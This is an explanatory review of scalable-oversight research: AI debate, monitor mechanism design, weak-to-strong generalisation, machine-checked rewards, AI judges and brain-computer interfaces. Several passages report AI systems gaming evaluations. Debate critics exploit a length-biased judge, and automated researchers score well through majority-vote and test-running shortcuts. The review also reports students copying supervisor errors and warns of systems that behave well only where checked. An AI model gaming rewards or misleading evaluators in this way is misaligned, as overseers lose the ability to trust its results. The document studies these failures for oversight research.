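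Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their best example is a dispute about how many primes lie in a given range. Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

Alice has to divide the total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, because only 11 and 13 are prime in that half. Alice has to divide the three, and claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the claim of two. Alice then claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15, and Bob disputes the last claim. Alice has to name the prime and chooses 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins.

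The judge only checked that Alice's figures added up and tested one number at the end, so she never had to count the primes herself. Wherever Alice put the error, a false total requires a false part, and Bob can keep picking out the false part until one number is left. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds.

The debate follows only one of the lines of argument that Alice and Bob could have pursued. Its outcome is still good evidence if both argue well, because Bob would have attacked a weaker point if there had been one. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go between two strong players. A novice who can't judge individual moves can still count the score at the end and see who won.

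Irving and colleagues imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma by citing an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge may not know what its terms mean, but she may still be able to see whether the conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept. Since Alice said this was the first mistake, she can't switch to an earlier one if the inference is sound. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and said that whether people could judge such debates well enough was an empirical question.

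### What a limited judge can decide

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, this judge can decide problems in P. If one AI system supplies a solution for it to check, it can decide problems in NP. With debate, the question takes the form of a chain:

Alice moves first and can choose each move, after seeing Bob's replies so far, so that the judge's final check succeeds however Bob plays.

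Alice has a winning strategy if the whole statement is true, and Bob has one if it is false. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, chains like this can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is deciding who would win a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

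The result assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power. These assumptions remove most of what makes judging difficult. Training can't produce optimal play, and nobody has shown that nearly optimal play is nearly as honest. People also tend to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they already disbelieve. Irving and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that the comparison with complexity theory is only an analogy.

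Two further omissions matter for the pension plan. The first is that judging the plan requires weighing many kinds of evidence, which a debate that follows one line of argument may not do properly. Alice would have to state an overall summary for Bob to attack in one place, and Irving and colleagues are unsure whether that works when the evidence can't be combined by something as simple as addition. The second omission concerns chance. Suppose Alice describes the next forty years and chooses for each year a favourable event with a 50% probability. Bob can't call any single year implausible, but if the events are independent, the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a trillion.

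A fallible judge is also a practical problem for training. In a research experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Debate kept the judge accurate for longer than training without a critic did, but only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably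 teach systems to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

Even a reliable judge has limited time, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their main construction, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge reads only Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this takes about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. They also proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits.

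A bit is a poor measure of human effort, since understanding one step of a research argument could take a day. The proof also gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so it assumes that Bob can find the faulty step.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano raised what became the best-known objection to debate, the problem of obfuscated arguments. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, the debater on the wrong side can build a long, complicated argument that the debater on the right side has no simple way to rebut. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes the worst case, in which one debater splits a question into many parts and gives a wrong answer to just one of them, but neither debater can feasibly work out which one.

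The paper's example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two different primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that it is prime. To support this, she splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. But he would have to find the smaller factor to identify the false claim, and nobody knows a practical way to find it for numbers this large. If he guesses, his chance of being right is one in a million.

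The judge can't solve this by ruling against every long argument in which Bob suspects an error he hasn't identified. Bob could also say he suspects an error among a million true claims, so honest long arguments would lose too. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so a system could learn to argue this way simply because such arguments win.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem for one class of tasks, computations that take a polynomial number of steps and consult human judgement along the way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a judge can verify such a computation with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts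 a contract, and a person would judge the same small number of sentences whether the contract was ten pages long or a thousand.

In the simplest case, both debaters follow an agreed procedure. Bob can carry it out himself and compare his results with Alice's. The first difference marks an error. Alice can't hide a mistake among a million ranges of her own choosing, because the procedure fixes the steps.

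Reliance on human judgement is also why there have to be two debaters. A 1992 theorem shows that a single powerful system can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the theorem applies only to precisely defined tasks and, according to the 2023 paper, fails when the verifier has to consult a black box such as human judgement. Having two systems compete makes verification possible in that case.

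Doubly-efficient debate requires the system to be able to write out its reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time and care. It therefore helps when people lack time, but not when the system reached its answer in a way that people couldn't follow however long they studied it. The proof also treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, so if people share a mistaken view of what a contract clause means, the debate will reproduce that mistake.

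In *prover-estimator debate*, the method in the 2025 paper, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, still splits the question into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is right. Suppose Alice makes a hundred claims, one of which is false, and no feasible computation can identify it. Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being right. If he treats the claims as independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only 37%, so he has cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the error. Alice can challenge one of his estimates, but she doesn't know which claim is false either.

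The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, assuming that arguments are stable. Roughly, this means that small errors in Bob's probabilities don't change the conclusion. This condition matters because an honest Alice might also make a hundred true claims, and Bob might not be able to tell that each deserves a probability of 100% instead of 99%. An argument with several independent lines of support can survive such errors, but a long proof that fails if any one step is wrong may not.

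### Oversight as a problem of incentives

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply mechanism design to oversight. This branch of economics studies how to set rules for participants who have private information and their own aims, such as bidders in an auction. In the paper's model of scalable oversight, a person relies on a weak but trusted monitor to control a stronger system, an arrangement the paper describes as increasingly common.

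The person wants an action *a* to match some fact about the world, θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Her loss is (*a* − θ)². The strong system can see θ, but has a bias *b* and wants the action to be θ + *b*. The monitor can't see θ or do the task, and it has a bias of its own, *w*, so it wants θ + *w*. It does see the strong system's bias exactly, perhaps by reading its chain of thought. The person can give the monitor one of three powers:

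- *Approval*: the monitor either lets the strong system do as it likes or imposes the action ½, which is the best choice for someone who knows nothing about θ.
- *Permissions*: the monitor limits the range of allowed actions, for example by capping a system that aims too high.
- *Rewards*: the monitor sets the strong system's reward for each action.

Giving the monitor more power always helps the monitor, but it doesn't always help the person. A monitor that sets the rewards can cancel the strong system's bias completely, but it will replace that bias with its own bias *w*, which leaves the person with a loss of *w*². A slightly biased monitor should therefore set the rewards only if the strong system is likely enough to be more biased. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the strong system has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and otherwise none. By the paper's formulas, approval is best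 for the person if *p* is below about 9%, permissions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that.

Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schedules that makes the strong system choose exactly θ, even though the monitor is biased. By choosing a schedule, the monitor in effect reports the strong system's bias, and the chosen schedule cancels the reported bias. Each schedule also rewards two extreme actions that are attractive to the strong system only if the report is false.

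Suppose the strong system's true bias is 0.3. The monitor is biased toward actions that are 0.1 too high, so it has an incentive to report 0.2. If it does, the strong system will choose an extreme action, such as 1.8, whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss would then be about 0.056, compared with only 0.01 for an honest report, so it reports honestly. To design the menu, the person needs only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

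The result is striking because nobody who judges the system ever learns whether its action was right. But the model assumes that the monitor can read the strong system's bias perfectly, so it solves the performance problem by assuming that part of the transparency problem is already solved. The solution is also fragile. If the monitor honestly misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the same extreme actions follow, and the person's average loss is about 0.081, barely less than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the strong system and always choosing ½. The paper is a preliminary draft and describes its examples as deliberately stylised. A real system's aims are unlikely to differ from a person's by a single number.

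### Judging the work and judging what produced it

The monitor in that model evaluates the strong system without evaluating its work. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation. A reader could evaluate a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, which is output-focused, or by considering the authors' reputations and the quality of the peer review, which is process-focused. Carlsmith's process-focused evaluation is broader than process feedback, because it also covers how developers trained a system and how it behaved on other tasks.

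Most evaluation depends both on the work itself and on what the evaluator knows about its source. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same detail would be poor evidence if the story came from a superintelligence, which could easily have made it up. Likewise, a manager who reviews an employee's code may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones. Her review can still be adequate if she has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding anything. Evaluators often have such reasons with human colleagues but may lack them with AI systems, so a review that is adequate for a person's work can be too weak for an AI system's.

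Critiques, decomposition and debate mainly strengthen the evaluation of outputs, and Carlsmith considers it an open question how far they can go. He doubts that a huge team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research. Human string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. He hopes people can do something easier, which is to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts. AI systems working at that level could run the experiments needed to improve evaluation methods before anyone has to rely on those methods for work further beyond human ability.

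Where people can no longer evaluate the output well, Carlsmith would rely more on evidence about the process that produced it. Researchers could study how systems behave when they move from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't, or look for signs of a system's aims in its internal workings. He warns that a system trying to mislead its evaluators could behave well on every task it expected them to check.

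## The case that limited or indirect human feedback is enough

People may not need to judge superhuman work directly. Developers could train a strong system on labels from a weaker judge, let a machine check the work, ask experts only to rule out wrong answers, or write principles for AI judges to apply. Each of these methods requires less from a mathematician than comparing two forty-page proofs.

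### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A pretrained model that can write complicated code may already represent internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, feedback only has to pick out that distinction from the many the model represents, rather than teach it what good code is, and a mediocre judge might be able to provide such feedback. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor.

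Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find the best it could do, which they called the strong ceiling.

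They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a test on Amazon reviews in which the supervisor was right 68.17% of the time, the student 68.60% and the ceiling model 72.15%. The student gained 0.43 points out of a possible 3.98, so the PGR was about 11%. A method that combined three weak supervisors raised the student to 71.14%, for a PGR of about 75%. Another method left the student less accurate than its supervisors, with a PGR of −29%. Because the whole gap was only about four percentage points, small changes in accuracy produced large changes in PGR.

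The models in the 2023 experiments were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst when trained as reward models on ChatGPT comparisons, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. That task is the closest of the three to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

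They also found partial remedies. On chess puzzles, it helped to have the small model train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one still. This chain brought little improvement on the language benchmarks and none on reward models. For the language benchmarks, they changed the training objective to reward the student for keeping its own confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size between the two models.

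### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest PGR since then comes from research done by AI systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The automated researchers reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

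One method in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reached a PGR of 0.93 and shows how little a weak supervisor may need to contribute. The method first searched the student's internal activations, without using any labels, for a direction that consistently separated better answers from worse ones. The search can't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chose the end that matched most of the supervisor's labels. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the direction and the supervisor agreed, and gave the rest very little weight.

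The methods transferred unevenly. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made code results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added half a point, which was within random variation. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too crude, so the failure may not reflect a fundamental limit.

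The automated researchers could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. Nobody would have such a server for an open conjecture. The experiment shows that weak labels can be enough when someone can measure which method works. Without correct answers, a developer has no strong ceiling and cannot calculate a PGR, so they would have to trust that a method that worked on tasks with known answers also works on tasks without them.

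A wide gap between supervisor and student may also limit how much the student improves. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that students improved more when the supervisor was closer to them in size. For example, a 7-billion-parameter student gained much more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. The 2023 language benchmarks showed no such decline, so the effect seems to depend on the task and method. Still, it is discouraging for people who want to supervise systems far more capable than they are.

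*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a weak supervisor can still be useful because it knows things the student doesn't. Across 180 training runs, students started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, while their supervisors, which had trained on correct answers, averaged 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct answers. The supervisors' labels therefore recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and what the students could reach with correct answers, a measure known as performance gap recovered (PGR). Students gained most on tasks where their answers had differed most from the supervisor's, which supports this explanation. People may likewise know things that a superhuman system doesn't, such as how they would feel about a proposed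 change to their pension.

Weak models can also help when human labels are limited. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model learned from 30% of a set of human preferences, then supervised larger models on the remaining data. On average, the larger models' answers won 56.6% of comparisons with a baseline, compared with 53.9% for models trained on the human labels. An automated preference model picked the winners, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

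### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The main objection to weak-to-strong training is that it rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones. If the mathematician always approves proofs with a certain kind of gap, a student that perfectly predicts her labels will approve them too. In 2022 Paul Christiano and colleagues called this possibility the human simulator, a superhuman model that reports what a person would say instead of its own best answer. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

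Their experiments show early signs of this. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy as a reward model often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on reward models and about 15 on language benchmarks, but finding that point requires correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors.

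A supervisor's errors may be harder to learn than the truth. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded copying and the larger models had more capacity for it. Rewarding students for confidently disagreeing with their supervisors reduced copying further. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question, and ignores the supervisor's label when the student seems to know it. Classifiers trained only on a set of science questions still worked to some extent on other subjects and levels of difficulty.

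The strength of this reply depends on how easily a large model can learn its supervisor's errors. A small model's mistakes may be too irregular for a large model to find a simple pattern in them, but a large model has read a vast amount of human writing and probably has a good internal model of how people judge things, so it could learn human mistakes more easily. If human errors are regular and compactly describable, as Yudkowsky complains, they would be among the easiest to copy. Burns and colleagues name this ease of copying as one of two important differences between their experiments and the real problem. The other is that their models had already read many human-level answers to similar tasks during pretraining, whereas no such text exists for superhuman work, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Both differences suggest that the published PGRs overstate what human labels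 would achieve.

### Rewards checked by machine

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, automatic checks take the place of the supervisor's labels. Their value depends on what they certify.

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so it checks the program's behaviour only on that input. If a program fails on 1% of possible inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests will all pass about 37% of the time. Fixed tests become even less reliable when they are used for training, because a system can learn to pass them without solving the general problem.

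A formal proof in a language such as Lean covers every case, and a gap on page 31 would make the check fail. The mathematician could skip the forty pages, but she would still have to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the checker can't confirm that the statement it proves expresses the conjecture she had in mind.

A specification can differ from what its author meant in ways that are easy to miss. If a sorting program only has to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list qualifies. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. In mathematics, a misplaced assumption can leave a theorem with no content. "Every odd number divisible by 2 is prime" has a valid proof, because no odd number is divisible by 2.

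Reading a specification is much less work than reading a long proof, and for many problems in mathematics and programming it may be the only human judgement needed to establish correctness. A pension plan is different, because nobody knows how to write "a good pension system" as a specification, and somebody has to decide how much today's workers should pay to protect retired people from poverty.

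Anthropic's automated researchers were scored on how accurately the student answered, but the human researchers wanted methods for learning from a weak supervisor, and the automated researchers exploited this difference. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On a task of judging whether code was correct, another ran the code against tests and read off the result. The score correctly recorded accurate predictions, but the methods were useless for their purpose. People detected these entries and disqualified them. Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

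Optimizing for a score can also damage whatever the score doesn't measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had automated researchers work on ten known alignment failures and measured the results with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. The paper checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and acknowledges that its methods may have damaged others. It also warns that the results may not carry over to the open-ended research that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

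### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure the cause isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a system's accuracy from such judgements. In the paper, a correct answer is an ordinary label and a ruled-out answer is a complementary label.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with *K* options, each of which belongs to a different expert's field. For each question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer is the option in her field. If she says yes, they have an ordinary label. If she says no, they have a complementary label, and they record whether the AI system avoided the option she ruled out. With *q* as the share of complementary labels that the system avoided, the estimate of its accuracy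 is:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because a correct answer is never the ruled-out option. There are *K* − 1 wrong options, and the researchers chose the expert at random, so a wrong answer matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1). With four options, the researchers observe a third of the system's errors. If the system picks a ruled-out option on 5% of questions, its true error rate is about 15% and its accuracy about 85%, which matches the formula's result of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

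Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes an average of 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 labels for four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimator mainly on GPT-5-nano. On a medical exam benchmark, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same as the accuracy measured on the full set of correct answers. On a broader benchmark, where the full set gave 78.0%, the average estimate was 77.0%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 12.5 points. Combining complementary with ordinary labels reduced it to 1.6 points and gave an average estimate of 78.0%. The researchers also used complementary labels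 to score candidates in an automated search for better ways to organise AI systems into a workflow. The resulting workflows did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts.

Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels in these tests from known answers instead of asking experts, so the labels were always right. Mistakes by real experts could distort the estimate a lot, because the formula multiplies them. With 16 options, if experts wrongly ruled out the system's correct answer on 1% of the questions, the estimate would fall by 15 points. Yin and colleagues mention several existing ways to handle biased or uncertain complementary labels, but leave their use to future work.

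The method suits a system whose advantage over humans is breadth. If a proof spanning several fields has a gap, a number theorist could confirm that the gap isn't in the number theory, but only if she could understand that part herself.

### Written principles and AI judges

People could also state what they want in general terms and leave the individual judgements to AI. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, and an AI judge picks which of two answers follows them better. These choices then train a reward model, much as human choices do in RLHF. According to Burns and colleagues, the method still begins with a phase of ordinary RLHF.

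A principle such as "prefer the proof with no gaps" takes a few seconds to write, but an AI judge still has to find the gaps. The judge may also be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for twelve biases, including those towards long answers and an assertive tone, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several.

Goel and colleagues studied a bias that is harder to notice, in favour of models that make the same mistakes as the judge. Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated, so a measure of shared mistakes must account for accuracy. If each model is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the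 models were instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another developer may not solve the problem. Across more than 100 open-weight models, the researchers found that models of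 similar capability from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were. If this trend continues, a judge will be most likely to miss a gap in a proof when the system that wrote the proof also missed it.

People can correct a biased judge with spot checks. Experts score a small random sample of answers that the judge has also scored. The average difference between the two sets of scores is an estimate of the judge's bias, which researchers subtract from its average over a much larger sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much expert work this can save. Let τ be the factor by which the judge stretches the expert labels, so that τ = 2 means half as many labels give the same precision. For judges that mark each answer right or wrong:

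τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges, then ρ² is at most ½ and τ is at most 2. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would therefore still need at least 500 with one, even if the judge scores a million answers.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 answers. At best, the judge objects to all 100 wrong answers and to 100 correct ones. Half of its objections are then mistaken, and using it saves about 44% of the expert labels. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 900 times but would save no labels.

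An uncorrected judge can rank models in the wrong order. This happens, for example, when several models answer yes-or-no questions, are all right wherever the judge is right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid. The judge marks a model wrong each time it answers correctly where the judge is mistaken, so the best model gets the lowest score.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving usually stayed below a factor of two and was often much smaller. It exceeded two when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. The limit is also higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the saving can be as high as a factor of 20. How much AI judges can save therefore depends on whether checking is easier than producing, which the case for AI assistance also assumes. The proof is about measuring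 average performance, so it doesn't directly limit how well an AI judge can train a system. It applies equally to crowdworkers and other human evaluators who stand in for experts.

A correction for an LLM judge's errors on one model may also fail on the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. Developers may therefore have to collect human labels for each new system.

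### Goals, specifications and spot checks

These approaches leave people with fewer judgements to make, but each judgement has wider effects. If the mathematician picks the wrong proof in an ordinary comparison, she spoils one label among thousands, but if she leaves a requirement out of a specification or words a principle badly, the mistake affects every reward that depends on it. People also still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, or what a pension system is for, because a machine check can't settle those questions. An AI system could help them see the consequences of each choice.

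Spot checks depend on the evaluator's ability to recognise faults. If she notices every fault and finds none in 300 randomly chosen pieces of work, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the pieces are faulty. If she would notice only half of the faults, she can be equally confident only that fewer than 2% are faulty. The checks can't set any limit on how common faults are if she would never notice them.

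Anthropic concludes from its experiment that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Its staff could still work out what the automated researchers had done and why. The company thinks this may become much harder, and warns of an "alien science" whose ideas people can't verify.

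## The case for connecting the evaluator's brain to the system

Critiques, proof checkers and spot checks work around the evaluator's limits. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces want to raise those limits by connecting her brain either to the system she judges or to a computer that reads her reactions.

### Merging with AI

Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second. Tim Urban explained it in a 2017 article on Neuralink for his blog, *Wait But Why*. People already use phones and computers as extensions of their minds, Musk reasoned, but they have to type or speak their thoughts, which is very slow by a computer's standards. A fast enough link could make an AI system an extra layer of the brain. It would work with the cortex much as the cortex works with the limbic system, an older set of structures involved in emotion and motivation.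 Long's post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that widespread merging with AI would also solve the problem of controlling it, "because we are the AI collectively".

Altman made a similar case in his 2017 essay "The Merge". In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he guessed that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) Altman expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant, so he thought merging was probably the best outcome. He used "merge" loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

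Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives a more political reason for the same hope, arguing that it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

In January 2026 OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), Merge Labs is combining biology, devices and AI to develop interfaces with much higher bandwidth. OpenAI expects these interfaces to rely on AI that can interpret a person's intent from limited and noisy signals, and it plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for science. It presents the technology as a more natural way to use AI and does not claim that it would help anyone judge or control AI systems.

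niplav looked for a public explanation of how merging would make AI safe and found none, and considers most proposals to be faster interaction under another name. niplav also rejects the comparison with the limbic system, because the parts of a brain don't relate to each other as a person would to a more intelligent agent with different goals.

For human feedback, the case for a link comes down to three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

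- *Richer approval signals*: brain recordings could reveal more about an evaluator's reaction than a rating does.
- *Faster supervision*: she could follow a system's work as it happened and intervene sooner.
- *Enhanced evaluators*: an implant could make her better at judging the work.

Long developed the idea of richer signals in conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. The judge in an AI debate normally just picks a winner, but a recording of her brain activity might also show how strongly she agreed and how she felt about each argument. Developers could also train a model to imitate her brain activity along with her words, in the hope that it would learn to think more like her. Someone would first have to work out which signals correspond to which feelings. Long leaves open whether this would be much better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10.

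Tom Burns argues for faster supervision in *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*. His project examines whether brain-computer interfaces could, within five years, provide real-time oversight of very advanced AI and allow quicker intervention.

Some advocates of enhancement have the much larger goal of producing people who are three to six standard deviations better at thinking about the relevant problems than today's most capable people, perhaps because an implant has expanded their working memory. Such people might discover how to align a superintelligent system, or persuade governments to pause its development. If this worked, it would address the performance problem directly, because the evaluator would understand more of what she was judging.

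### Turning a brain response into a reward

Researchers have built simple versions of the approval signal, mostly to train robots. They use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp and needs no surgery. When people notice a mistake, the recording shows a characteristic change called an error-related potential. The response is involuntary, so an observer can give feedback without pressing a button. The simplest way to use it has four steps:

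1. A person watches a robot while an EEG cap records her brain activity. The researchers already know which of the robot's actions are mistakes.
2. A classifier learns to tell recordings that follow mistakes from recordings that follow correct actions.
3. After each new action, the classifier estimates the probability *p* that the person has just noticed a mistake.
4. The robot receives a reward of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8, for example, the reward is 0.2.

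In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) had seven people watch a simulated wheeled robot steer around obstacles. The robot moved once every 1.5 seconds, which gave them time to assess each move. Calibration took 20 minutes and used correct moves from a standard route-finding algorithm. Each person then gave about 25 minutes of feedback, or 1,000 labels.

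The researchers used these labels to train a rough policy rather than directly as a reward. The policy guided the robot's early exploration while it learned from a separate reward for reaching the goal. This worked with five of the seven people, whose responses the classifier read with 60% to 67% accuracy. It failed with the other two, whose responses it read with 56% and 57% accuracy. With only the reward for reaching the goal, the robot struggled to learn the task because it rarely got there by chance.

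*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) made 1 − *p* part of the reward. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting any of four obstacles. The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, and the classifier's accuracy was usually between 70% and 90%.

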